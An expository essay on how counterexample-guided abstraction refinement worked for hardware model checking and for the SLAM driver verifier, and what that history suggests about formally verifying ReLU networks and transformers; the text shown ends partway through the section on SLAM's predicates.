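# What the history of abstraction refinement in software and hardware model checking predicts for verifying large neural networks

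## The refinement loop, and how a neural network differs from a program

Model checking automatically checks whether a system can reach a forbidden state. It covers every possible behaviour of a design, whereas testing covers only a sample. It dates from the early 1980s, and chip designers were the first to adopt it. The main obstacle is state explosion, which means that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables or components. For example, a circuit with 500 one-bit memory cells has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, far too many to visit one by one.

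Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a way around this obstacle. A tool tries to prove the property on a simplified version of the system and adds detail only where the simplification raises a false alarm. In the years after 2000, the method made automatic proof practical for some chip designs and for Windows device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware, but it stalled on other programs. Neural networks now pose a similar problem because exact analysis is intractable, and the leading verifiers also simplify first and refine afterwards. Whether the history of CEGAR gives grounds for expecting proof to reach networks as large as today's language models depends on which features of programs the method relied on and whether networks share them.

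### How the loop works

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of which are initial, and a relation that fixes which states can follow which. For a program, a state is one complete assignment of values to its variables, and a run is a sequence of states that respects the relation. A safety property requires that something never happen, so any violation shows up in a finite run. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011), a retrospective on Microsoft's engine for checking drivers, gives the example of a lock that a program must acquire and release in strict alternation. If a program acquires the lock twice in a row, the run up to the second acquisition shows the violation. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, and only an infinite run can violate it.

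*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000), the paper that named the method, builds the simplified system with a map h that sends every real state to an abstract one, usually many to one. An abstract state A can step to an abstract state B whenever some real state in A can step to some real state in B. The abstract system is therefore an over-approximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Applying h to each state in a real run gives a run of the abstract system, so if no abstract run violates the property, no real run does either, provided h never merges two states that differ on a statement the property mentions. A violation in the abstract system may not be real, however, because some abstract runs may match no real run. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg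 and colleagues, 2003) explains that an under-approximation instead removes behaviour, so a violation in the simplified system is always real, but a proof about it may not hold for the original.

The paper from 2000 illustrates false alarms with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. This is a liveness property, but the loop has the same four steps for safety properties.

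1. Abstract. Merge green and yellow into one state, "go". Since yellow can follow green, the abstract light can step from go to go. Since red follows yellow, it can also step from go to red.
2. Check. A model checker explores the two-state system and finds a violation: the endless run red, go, go, go and so on.
3. Test the counterexample on the real light. After red comes green, then yellow, and then red is the only possibility. No real run stays in go for a third step, so the counterexample is spurious.
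4. Refine. Split go so that the spurious run disappears, and return to the second step. Here the only possible split restores green and yellow, and the check succeeds.

With only three states, abstracting first saves no work, because refinement restores the original system. The method helps only when the proof can succeed with most states still merged.

On larger systems the tool has to work out where to split, as a second example in the paper shows. Twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, form four groups of three, and the model checker reports an abstract run through all four groups in order. The tool replays this run on the real system, tracking every state that a matching real run could have reached. These are first 1, 2 and 3, then 4, 5 and 6, then only 9, then none, because state 9 has no step into the fourth group. The abstract step from the third group to the fourth exists only because of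 state 7, which has such a step but which no real run reaches. Merging 7 with 9 caused the false alarm, so the refinement has to separate them. State 8 is neutral and can go on either side. When there are many neutral states the choice matters a lot, and Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest adequate split, the one that adds the fewest abstract states, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their tool groups all the neutral states with state 7 and accepts an abstraction somewhat larger than necessary.

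A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Over-approximation makes the loop sound. Refinement makes it complete, at least on a finite system, because each refinement splits a group of states and no group can shrink below a single state. But as Ball and colleagues point out, a program, unlike a chip, can have infinitely many states, and the loop may then refine forever, removing one spurious counterexample after another. In practice such a run ends in a timeout, exhausted memory or a lack of progress, with neither a proof nor a real violation.

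The idea predates its name. Robert Kurshan's localization reduction, which he described in a 1994 book, starts with the few components of a design closest to the property and lets the rest behave arbitrarily. When a counterexample is spurious, the procedure adds back more variables. Around 2000, Clarke's group automated a finer-grained version for hardware, and the SLAM team independently did the same for C programs.

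### Neural networks and the questions put to them

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Ax + b with a fixed weight matrix A and a fixed vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give a small example with two inputs and three neurons in the middle, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs.

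A verification query has two parts, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), the input set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the condition is that a margin, which is a linear combination of the outputs, stays positive everywhere in the box. The standard case is local robustness, where each pixel of an image may vary by at most a distance ε and the score of the original class must stay above the score of every other class. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that this is a reachability question, which asks whether any input in the starting region leads to an output in the region where the decision is wrong. In this respect a network is a transition system whose runs have one step.

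Because each ReLU has only two linear pieces, such queries are decidable for ReLU networks, meaning that an algorithm exists which always ends with the right answer. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) gives a procedure that guesses whether each ReLU is on or off. This leaves a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that standard methods solve in polynomial time. In Bollig's small network, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron for x₂ is always on and the one for −x₂ is always off. Only the neuron for x₁ − x₂ is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign. The output equals x₁ if that neuron is on and x₂ if it is off, so in both cases it is at most 1. With fifty unstable neurons, the number of cases can reach 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion.

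A cleverer algorithm almost certainly cannot always avoid the explosion, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Bollig presents a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three alternatives each. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) evaluates a clause, since it is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. A second expression, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, is zero exactly when r is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero restricts each input to a truth value. The network's count of satisfied clauses can then reach the total number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete. Restricting the shape of the network does not help in the worst case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU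 Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even with only two layers, and Bournez and colleagues show that finding a violation remains NP-complete when no layer has more than four neurons.

These theorems rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, but they don't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train. The history of CEGAR gives us reason not to read too much into them. Finding the coarsest refinement is also NP-hard, yet Clarke's group still found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu chip design.

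A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector of numbers, called the embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feedforward part. In the attention part, learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. For each position, the model computes scores by multiplying the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. The attention part then outputs the weighted sum of the values. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it uses these exponentials and multiplies queries with keys, both of which depend on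 the input. The feedforward part is a small network of the kind already described, applied to each position separately. After the last layer, the model selects a next token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

### Where networks and programs part ways

One pass through a network has no loops, recursion or heap (the memory a program claims and frees as it runs). A network verifier therefore doesn't need the special techniques that the SLAM team used for procedures that call one another without limit and for pointers, which let two variables refer to the same memory. Refinement on a ReLU network also has to end, because each split fixes one neuron as on or off and there are finitely many neurons. The same is true of refinement for hardware, but not always for software.

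This advantage applies mainly to piecewise-linear networks. Bollig shows that if the activation functions include the sigmoid and tanh, together with a logarithmic variant of ReLU, deciding general specifications is equivalent to an unsolved question that Alfred Tarski posed about real arithmetic with exponentials. Allowing a tolerance in the specification avoids much of this difficulty. Bournez and colleagues prove that for most common smooth activations, the query is again NP-complete if the verifier may ignore violations within a small margin of the boundary. Their theorem does not cover softmax attention, which is a different construction.

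The second limit is repetition. Bournez and colleagues study a fixed ReLU network of width four whose output becomes its next input. If the number of rounds is written in tally marks, finding a violation is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, which can express exponentially more rounds in the same space, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains much harder problems than NP does. With no limit on the rounds, the problem is undecidable, since such a network can simulate any computer program. Their construction concerns plain ReLU networks and stores an unbounded memory in the digits of a single exact number, which no physical machine can do. But a language model that writes token by token also feeds its output back into its input, so a claim about a whole answer covers one pass per token, while a theorem about the next token covers only a single pass.

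Testing a counterexample also takes less computation on a network. In SLAM, the candidate counterexample is a path through the simplified program. SLAM tests it by building and solving a logical formula to determine whether any input could make the real program follow that path. In Li and colleagues' loop, the candidate is a concrete input, so the verifier just runs the network on it.

The remaining differences look less favourable. Ball and colleagues found that driver rules are mostly "control-dominated", meaning that whether a driver obeys them depends on the order in which it calls certain functions. The tool needs only a few predicates (true-or-false statements such as x > 0) about the data. In a network, nearly everything is data. The closest thing to control flow is the pattern of neurons that are on and off, and arithmetic on all the inputs determines that pattern.

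Networks are also densely connected. Kurshan's localization and its successors use a graph of which variables depend on which, and leave out those far from the property. In a fully connected network, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so one step back from the output the graph includes a whole layer, and distance doesn't show which of its neurons to leave out. Convolutional networks have fewer connections, but a transformer's attention lets each position draw on all earlier positions. Even if many weights are tiny, a sound verifier cannot treat them as zero without accounting for the error.

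Clarke and colleagues take their first abstraction from the text of the design, where conditions such as x < y mark distinctions its engineers thought important. A trained network has no such text. Bollig compares the maximum network with a second one of the same shape, which has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. It seems to compute roughly the larger number, but its weights contain no label for that idea or for any intermediate step towards it, even though the network has only three hidden neurons.

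The last gap concerns the property to be verified. People can write down the rules for using a driver's interface, but they can't define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that if they could, there would probably be no need for the network. They can state only narrower properties exactly, such as that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, that a loan decision ignores an applicant's gender, or that a compressed network agrees with the original on a given set of inputs.

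## Hardware: leaving most of the design out

A circuit with 500 latches, or one-bit memory cells, has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ states. Model checkers of the 1990s handled states in sets rather than one at a time. They stored each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one variable after another and shares repeated parts. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, reported in 1999 that this technique could handle more than 10²⁰ states and usually hundreds of variables. On larger systems the diagrams became too big for the computers of the time. Their size also depends on the order of the variables. Finding a good order often took manual work, and many circuits have none. Anyone with a larger design had to remove part of it before checking the rest.

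### Deciding what to leave out

The most cautious way to remove logic is to keep only the property's cone of influence. The tool starts from the variables in the property, adds every variable that affects their next values, then every variable that affects those, and stops when it finds nothing new. The rest of the circuit has no effect on the property, so removing it causes no false alarms. How much this removes varies a lot. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, it removed 30 of the 40 variables in one benchmark but only 4 of the 50 in a model of a PCI bus, which connects the components of a computer.

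Kurshan's localization also cuts variables inside the cone of influence by letting them take any value at any step. Its drawback is that it must either keep a variable in full or leave it completely free.

Clarke's group wanted settings in between, and the map h from real to abstract states provides them. The construction is called existential abstraction because an abstract step needs only one corresponding real step. A proof about the abstract system carries over to the real one whenever the property concerns all runs, but it may not when the property says that some run exists. For example, a proof that "from every state, the circuit can get back to its reset state" may rely on a way back that exists in the abstract system but not in the real circuit.

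The tool still needs a good first choice of h, which it builds from the conditions in the design's text. In an example from the paper, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and a third variable, reset, is true or false, which gives 18 states. The text contains the conditions x = y, x < y, y = 2 and reset = TRUE. The tool groups conditions that share a variable, so x and y form one cluster and reset forms another. Within a cluster, it merges all values that give the same result for every condition. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) merge, for instance, because x = y is true of both and the other two conditions are false of both. This reduces the nine pairs to five classes and the 18 states to ten. A map that treated x and y separately could merge (0, 0) with (1, 1) only by merging 0 with 1 in each variable, which would also put (0, 1) in the same class, even though x < y is true of (0, 1) and false of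 (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Clusters also affect refinement, because an abstract state combines one class from each cluster and the tool refines by splitting classes within clusters. Finding the coarsest split is NP-hard in general, but Clarke and colleagues proved that it takes only polynomial time when there are no neutral states (states that could go on either side). Their algorithm for that case compares two values of the same cluster and separates them if exchanging one for the other would move some state to the other side. The tool puts all neutral states on one side from the start, so it can use this algorithm for every refinement.

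Abstraction saved much more time on some designs than on others. On the PCI bus, the time to check ten properties fell from 2,343 seconds with cone-of-influence reduction alone to 546 seconds with abstraction. On the benchmark where cone-of-influence reduction had already removed 30 of 40 variables, the time fell only from 35 to 30 seconds.

### The Fujitsu processor

The group's main industrial test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu, a single chip with a coprocessor, a display controller, input and output units and five bus bridges. Its description took about 61,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Two of the best model checkers of the day failed on a reduced version with about 500 latches, even though one computed the cone of influence first. In the new tool's input language, that version had about 350 variables, many of which stood for more than one latch. The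 tool abstracted 144 of these variables, refined the abstraction three times, and found a subtle, previously undiscovered bug.

However, Fujitsu's engineers had already done much of the abstraction by hand, cutting the design to about 10,600 lines, roughly a sixth of the original, before Clarke's group received it. The tool then simplified about 40 percent of the remaining variables. This is also a single case, and its main result was a bug. Finding the bug required the abstraction to keep enough detail to expose one fault, whereas a proof would have required it to exclude every possible violation.

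### Searching for bugs without an abstraction

While Clarke's group was improving abstraction, Clarke was also working with Armin Biere and others on a method that did without it. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In 1999 such solvers could already handle formulas with thousands of variables. Biere and colleagues used them for bounded model checking, which asks whether the circuit can violate the property within k steps. For a safety property, the formula is

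I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (some sᵢ is forbidden),

where I is true of the initial states and T is the transition relation, copied once for each step. Any solution spells out a violating run. If there is none, the tool increases k and tries again.

Their example is a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts, because each shift is meant to bring in a 0. A design error brings in a 1 instead. The property is that the register eventually becomes empty. Only an endless run can violate it, so the formula also requires the last state to lead back to an earlier one. With k = 2, the solver can satisfy the formula by setting every bit to 1 in all three states, so that the register stays full forever.

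This method drops three of the four steps in the loop. It has no abstraction, so it produces no spurious counterexamples and has nothing to refine. If k grows by one each time, the first violation it finds is a shortest one, which makes it easier for an engineer to understand. But when the solver finds no solution, this rules out violations only within the first k steps. Bounded model checking therefore displaced abstraction as a way of finding bugs, but left open how to prove a design correct. The citation for a 2018 award to the method's inventors, quoted in lecture slides from TU Graz (2024), credits it with turning model checkers into "a standard tool for hardware verification".

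### Getting proofs out of failed searches

McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, found a way to extend such a result beyond k steps. When a formula has no solution, a SAT solver can output a proof of that fact, and the proof contains information about which states the circuit can reach. McMillan's procedure divides the formula after the first step. Part A contains the initial condition and the first step, and part B contains the remaining steps and the violation. From the solver's proof, a simple procedure computes a third formula P, called an interpolant, with three properties:

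- P follows from A.
- P contradicts B.
- P mentions only variables that A and B share, which are those describing the state after the first step.

P is therefore true of every state the circuit can reach in one step, and perhaps of others. No state that satisfies P can reach a violation in the remaining k − 1 steps. The procedure adds the states that satisfy P to its starting set and computes another interpolant, repeating this until it finds no new states. It then has a set that contains every reachable state and no forbidden one, which completes the proof.

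The over-approximation brings back false alarms, because once the starting set includes states that the circuit never reaches, the solver may find a violation that begins in one of them. The procedure then restarts with a larger k. This is still abstraction and refinement, but only k changes, and nobody has to choose which variables to keep or which states to split. McMillan proved that a large enough k always settles the question, though the resulting formula may be too large for the solver.

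McMillan tested interpolation on 20 true properties of the instruction cache unit in Sun's PicoJava II processor. Engineers had originally proved them with BDDs, using manual directives to remove irrelevant logic. McMillan made the benchmarks hard by deleting those directives and attaching a neighbouring unit, which added much more irrelevant logic. The BDD-based checker could then prove none of the properties within 1,800 seconds, while interpolation proved 19. A competing method, which used a SAT solver to select an abstraction and BDDs to check it, proved 18 and was slower on most of them. Since the difficulty came from logic that the proofs did not need, the experiment mainly measured how well each method ignored that logic.

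The abstract of *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022) still ranks McMillan's interpolation algorithm as state of the art for hardware, about 20 years after he published it. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) describes how interpolation later spread from circuits to software, where tools also use it to find predicates.

### One state and one clause at a time

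Both SAT-based methods copy the circuit once for each step, so their formulas grow with k. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced an algorithm whose formulas never cover more than one step. Bradley called it IC3, and others call it property-directed reachability (PDR).

IC3 keeps a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. The first contains exactly the initial states, and each Fᵢ contains every state that the circuit can reach in at most i steps, possibly with others. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

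1. Look for a state s in Fₖ that can reach a violation in one step. If there is none, add another set to the sequence.
2. If there is one, try to show that the circuit cannot reach s within a certain number of steps. If another state t leads to s and stands in the way, deal with t first. If this chain of predecessors arrives at an initial state, the violation is real.
3. Otherwise, generalise. A full description of s fixes the value of every latch, but the reason why it is unreachable may involve only a few of them. The algorithm drops as many latches from the description as it can, and ends up with a clause such as "latches 3 and 17 are never both on".
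4. Add the clause to the sets for which it is valid. When two neighbouring sets have the same clauses, the property is proved.

Steps 2 and 3 test a clause c by checking whether Fᵢ ∧ c ∧ T implies c′, where c′ is the same clause about the next state. That is, if a state is in Fᵢ and satisfies c, every state one step later must also satisfy c. The initial states must satisfy c too. These queries are very small, and on one benchmark Bradley's program made 753,335 of them in 178 seconds. It reached k = 119 and finished with a proof of 1,723 clauses.

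In CEGAR's terms, a possible false alarm is now a single state rather than a whole run, and each refinement is a single clause. Bradley draws this connection and describes the clauses as new predicates in a form of predicate abstraction. The third step matters because a good clause rules out many states at once, including some unrelated to s. A variant that generated lower-quality clauses faster proved 28 fewer of the properties in the 2010 hardware model checking competition. The original came third there, behind tools that combined several methods.

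Developers have since built older forms of abstraction into IC3 as well. The version in ABC, a verification tool from Berkeley, has an optional step that abstracts latches and refines the result, as the pseudocode in *AutoPDR* (2026) shows. CEGAR for hardware is therefore now used mainly as a component of engines like IC3. Engineers seldom need to run the original loop around a separate model checker, because the engine approximates and refines as it goes.

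### How far the current tools reach

According to *Beyond Lemma Sharing* (2026), IC3 is a core component of most modern tools for checking hardware safety. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) lists rIC3, an implementation of IC3, as the winner in public competition for bit-level safety properties in both 2024 and 2025.

*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results on 330 bit-level safety problems. Each tool had an hour per problem on a machine with 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. rIC3 solved 274 problems, proving 175 safe and finding violations in 99, and reached no answer on the other 56, or 17 percent. The organisers had first removed every problem that all participants could solve within ten seconds, so the failure rate on ordinary designs is probably lower. They also ran a 2020 version of ABC for comparison, and it solved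 255. Five years of work on the engines therefore added 19 problems on this set, or about 7 percent.

Memory was harder. In the track for designs with arrays, which represent blocks of memory, the best tool solved 165 of 310 problems.

Since 2024, tools in the bit-level safety track of the Hardware Model Checking Competition have had to supply a certificate with each proof, which a separate program checks (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*). A user can accept a proof whose certificate passes without trusting the hundreds of thousands of queries behind it. Of the 992 certificates for proofs in the 2025 bit-level tracks, 9 were wrong.

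### Letting a language model choose the abstraction

Automatic methods for choosing an abstraction mostly rely on a circuit's structure, which can make irrelevant parts look relevant. Suppose a small processor can add, subtract or compute a bitwise AND, and the property concerns only addition. All three operations feed the same result signal, so all three are in the cone of influence, even though an engineer would see at once that subtraction and AND don't matter.

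*NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make this judgement. The model reads the specification and the property, picks out relevant signals, and rewrites individual statements in the circuit's description. In the example, the new statement still computes the sum when the instruction is an addition, and otherwise allows any result.

The model's judgement doesn't have to be reliable, because a solver checks every rewritten statement. If S is the original statement, Ŝ the new one, V the signals and Y the values left open, the condition is

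∀V ∃Y [S(V, Y) ⇒ Ŝ(V, Y)].

The new statement must allow everything that the old one allowed. If each rewritten statement passes this check and the others are unchanged, the new circuit over-approximates the original, and a proof about it holds for the original too. A bad suggestion can therefore waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. When the model checker reports a violation, NeuroAbs identifies which of the open values caused it and restores those statements. On average this took 1.65 rounds and about seven seconds.

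The language model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. With instructions and eight worked examples, 95 percent of its rewritten statements passed the check. Without the instructions or examples, 96 percent passed, but only because the model mostly copied the original statements. The average number of statements it simplified fell from 236 to about 4.

Yan and colleagues tested the system on three open-source processors and a communication chip. On the proofs the model checkers could complete, the average time fell from 607 to 335 seconds for AVR, the winner of the 2020 competition, and from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds for rIC3. These gains look smaller once the language model's time is counted. It needed 3.7 seconds to rewrite a single statement, about twice what rIC3 saved on an average proof. On the eight larger cases for which the paper gives totals, rewriting took between 274 and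 664 seconds, compared with AVR's average saving of 272 seconds.

The benefit is clearer on problems that neither tool could prove in reasonable time. On these, the average number of steps that bounded model checking covered in 23,600 seconds rose from 129 to 225 on the processor Flute, and from 109 to 125 on the smaller Piccolo. The larger gain on Flute matches the larger share of the design that the abstraction removed. In one Flute case, it cut the number of inputs, latches and gates from about 1.27 million to 300,000, whereas in a typical Piccolo case it cut the number by less than a tenth. Even the deeper searches ended without a proof, though the processors' descriptions have fewer than 20,000 lines.

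### When the property needs the arithmetic

Abstraction worked on these designs largely because many properties depended on a small part of the circuit. For example, a processor can add correctly even if its subtraction logic is wrong. Fujitsu's engineers could discard five-sixths of a description and still find a bug in the rest. McMillan made easy properties hard to check by adding logic that did not affect them.

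Multipliers don't allow this kind of reduction. When two 32-bit numbers are multiplied, the 32nd bit of the product, counting from the lowest, depends on all 64 input bits. Each bit of one number is multiplied by a bit of the other in that column of the long multiplication, and carries arrive from all the columns below. The cone of influence therefore removes nothing. Freeing even one input bit, as localization would, breaks the link between the inputs and the product that a correctness proof has to establish. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the BDD for the middle bit of a product also grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables.

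Tools usually deal with a multiplier by leaving it out. Yan and colleagues describe one version of IC3 that replaces the outputs of multipliers and adders with free inputs. AVR replaces arithmetic operations with uninterpreted functions and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Either method can be enough to prove that a processor sends the right operands to the multiplier and stores the result in the right register, but neither can show that the result is the product. The competition's published results do not list arithmetic circuits separately, so they give no failure rate for them.

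Multipliers are the closest thing in hardware to a neural network, which consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Networks are easier to verify in some respects, because their weights are constants and their verifiers usually reason about real numbers, which makes each layer linear up to the activation function. For a hardware multiplier, a proof has to cover every pair of inputs and account for every carry. Attention loses part of this advantage because it multiplies queries by keys, and both vary with the input. A verifier can't treat a network's arithmetic as a black box, because whether the network keeps its decision depends on the numbers it computes.

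## Device drivers: finding the few facts that matter

Kurshan's localization either keeps a variable in full or frees it completely, and neither choice suits C programs. A 32-bit integer has about four billion values, so keeping many such variables in full takes a lot of computation. Freeing one discards everything about it, including facts the proof may need, such as whether it is positive. Predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997, keeps only those facts. The tool takes a list of them, called predicates, and merges all states that agree on the whole list. With k predicates there are at most 2ᵏ abstract states at each point in the program, however many values the variables can take.

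The hard part is finding a short list of predicates that suffices for the proof. SLAM starts with the predicates in the rule and gets the others from false alarms.

### From C code to a Boolean program

SLAM checks whether a driver's C code obeys a rule for using a Windows interface. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes these rules as small pieces of code that run whenever the driver calls certain functions. The lock rule has one variable, which records whether the lock is locked. When the driver acquires the lock, the rule's code checks that the lock is free and marks it as locked. When the driver releases the lock, the code checks that it is locked and marks it as free. A failed check leads to an error state. SLAM inserts this code into the driver at the relevant calls to produce an instrumented program. The driver obeys the rule exactly when the instrumented program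 can never reach the error state.

A driver has no main procedure, because Windows calls its functions from outside. SLAM therefore also needs a handwritten model of the driver's surroundings. This model consists of a main procedure that can call any of the driver's functions, and simplified substitutes for the Windows functions that the driver calls. If a substitute leaves out something the real function can do, a proof may miss a violation.

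The tool then translates the instrumented program into a Boolean program with the same branches, loops and procedure calls. The Boolean program's only variables are bits, one for each predicate on the list. The bit for x > 0 is called {x > 0}.

To translate a statement S, the tool has to work out how S changes each predicate φ. It uses the weakest precondition wp(S, φ), which is the condition that must hold before S for φ to hold afterwards. For an assignment, the tool gets this condition by replacing the variable in φ with the expression on the right-hand side. If S is x := x + 1 and φ is x > 0, the weakest precondition is x + 1 > 0, or x ≥ 0 for whole numbers. The Boolean program cannot test x ≥ 0 directly, since it has only the predicates on its list. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, in *SLAM2*, a paper on the engine's second version, give the general translation:

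{φ} := true if F(wp(S, φ)), false if F(wp(S, ¬φ)), and * otherwise.

Here F(ψ) is the weakest combination of predicates on the list that implies ψ, and * means that the bit can take either value. A theorem prover checks which combinations imply ψ. Suppose x > 0 is the only predicate on the list. If it is true before x := x + 1, it is still true afterwards. If it is false, it may become true (x goes from 0 to 1) or stay false (x goes from −5 to −4), so the bit is set to *.

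At a condition, the Boolean program takes the same branch as the C program if the predicates determine which one that is, and can take either if they don't. It can therefore follow every path the C program can, and possibly others.

Some of the extra paths arise because the translation updates each bit separately. For example, if a block of code copies y into both x and z, then afterwards x = 1 and z = 1 are either both true or both false. Without a predicate about y, the Boolean program gives each bit the value * and loses the connection between them. Updating the bits separately takes much less computation, and for drivers the loss seldom matters.

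Pointers are another complication, because an assignment through a pointer could in principle change any variable, which would turn most of the bits into *. SLAM first runs a separate analysis to find which variables each pointer can refer to, and this usually leaves only a few.

A model checker then explores the Boolean program. It stores sets of states as BDDs, as hardware tools do, but it must also handle procedure calls nested to any depth. For each procedure it computes a summary of how a call changes the bits, and reuses the summary wherever the program calls that procedure again.

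Ball and Rajamani, in *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, an early paper on SLAM, estimate how long these steps take. In the worst case, the time needed to build and explore the Boolean program grows linearly with the size of the code but exponentially with the number of predicates. In practice, they found that the time needed to build it grew with about the cube of the number of predicates. Verifying a long driver is therefore feasible if its proof needs few facts, but verifying a short program may not be if its proof needs many.

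### A lock behind two tests

The running example in the SLAM retrospective is a routine that uses a spinlock, a lock that a waiting processor checks repeatedly until it is free. The routine acquires the lock if x > 0, works with two buffers and a counter, and releases the lock if x > 0. Since x does not change in between, the routine obeys the rule. The rule supplies one predicate, which is true when the lock is held.

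| Instrumented program | First Boolean program | Second Boolean program |
|---|---|---|
| if x > 0, acquire the lock | acquire the lock or skip this step | if {x > 0}, acquire the lock |
| work with the buffers and the counter | do nothing | do nothing |
| if x > 0, release the lock | release the lock or skip this step | if {x > 0}, release the lock |

The first Boolean program has no bit for x, so each test can come out true or false regardless of the other. This gives four paths, but the real routine can follow only two of them. The model checker reports the path that skips the acquisition and then releases a lock the routine does not hold.

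SLAM tests this path by symbolic execution. It follows the path through the C code with unknown values and collects the conditions those values must satisfy. The path skips the first branch, which requires x > 0 to be false, and then enters the second, which requires x > 0 to be true. No value of x satisfies both, so the path is spurious. SLAM then takes the predicates that occur in the proof of this contradiction, here only x > 0, and adds them to the list.

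In the second Boolean program, both tests read the same bit, so they always agree. The model checker finds no path to the error state, which completes the proof. The two predicates divide the billions of possible values of x into only two groups, and the proof doesn't involve the buffers or the counter.

### Predicates from an impossible path

In this example the two conflicting conditions are easy to see. A path through a real driver can contain hundreds of conditions, most of which have nothing to do with why the path is impossible, and adding all of them to the list would make the next Boolean program too expensive. Ball and colleagues show how SLAM2 picks out the relevant ones with a small program:

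```
x := y
x := x + 1
if a > 0 then a := a + 1
if x = y + 2 then error
```

The error cannot happen, because `x` equals `y + 1` when the program reaches the last line. A Boolean program without any predicates can still reach the error, for example by skipping the change to `a` and entering the last branch. SLAM2 follows this path backwards from the error and keeps a list of what must be true for the rest of the path to happen.

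1. At the last line the path enters the branch, so x = y + 2 must hold.
2. At the line before, the path skips the change to a, so a > 0 must be false. The list now has two entries.
3. Together, the two assignments give x the value y + 1. SLAM2 puts y + 1 in place of x in the first entry, which becomes y + 1 = y + 2. The entry about a stays as it is.

A solver finds that the list is now contradictory and returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a small subset of the entries that is contradictory by itself. Here the core is the single entry y + 1 = y + 2. SLAM2 looks up the earlier form of that entry, x = y + 2, and makes it a predicate. It adds no predicate about a, because the core contains no entry about a. In the next Boolean program, the assignments set {x = y + 2} to false, so the error is unreachable.

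One predicate is enough here only because SLAM2 translates the two assignments as a single block. The first version of SLAM translated each statement separately, so it would also have needed to track x = y + 1, because x = y + 2 is true after x := x + 1 exactly if x = y + 1 was true before.

With this method, every predicate is a condition from the program with some variables replaced. Craig interpolants, which McMillan used on circuits, are a more general source of predicates. A tool can cut an impossible path at any point and compute an interpolant between the two parts.

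Rümmer illustrates this with a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and each pass through its loop replaces a with b and b with a + b. The goal is to prove that the result, a, is never negative. Consider the path that goes through the loop twice and ends with a negative a. One interpolant for the point after the first pass is b ≥ 1. It follows from the first half of the path, which sets b to 1, and contradicts the second half, which copies b into a and requires a to be negative. This condition does not appear in the program's text, and it omits the exact value of b, the value of a, the loop counter and the function's argument, none of which are needed for the contradiction.

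In CEGAR, the tool computes an interpolant at every point along the spurious path. Each interpolant, together with the next statement, implies the next interpolant, and the last one contradicts the error. Once the tool adds them all to its list of predicates, the abstraction no longer contains that path to the error.

### Keeping each fact where it is needed

A predicate that matters in one part of a program is usually useless elsewhere. In the spinlock routine, a tool needs to track {x > 0} only from the first test to the second. A tool that tracks 30 predicates everywhere faces up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, at each point in the program. If it tracks only the predicates each point needs, and no point needs more than five, it faces at most 32 combinations at each point.

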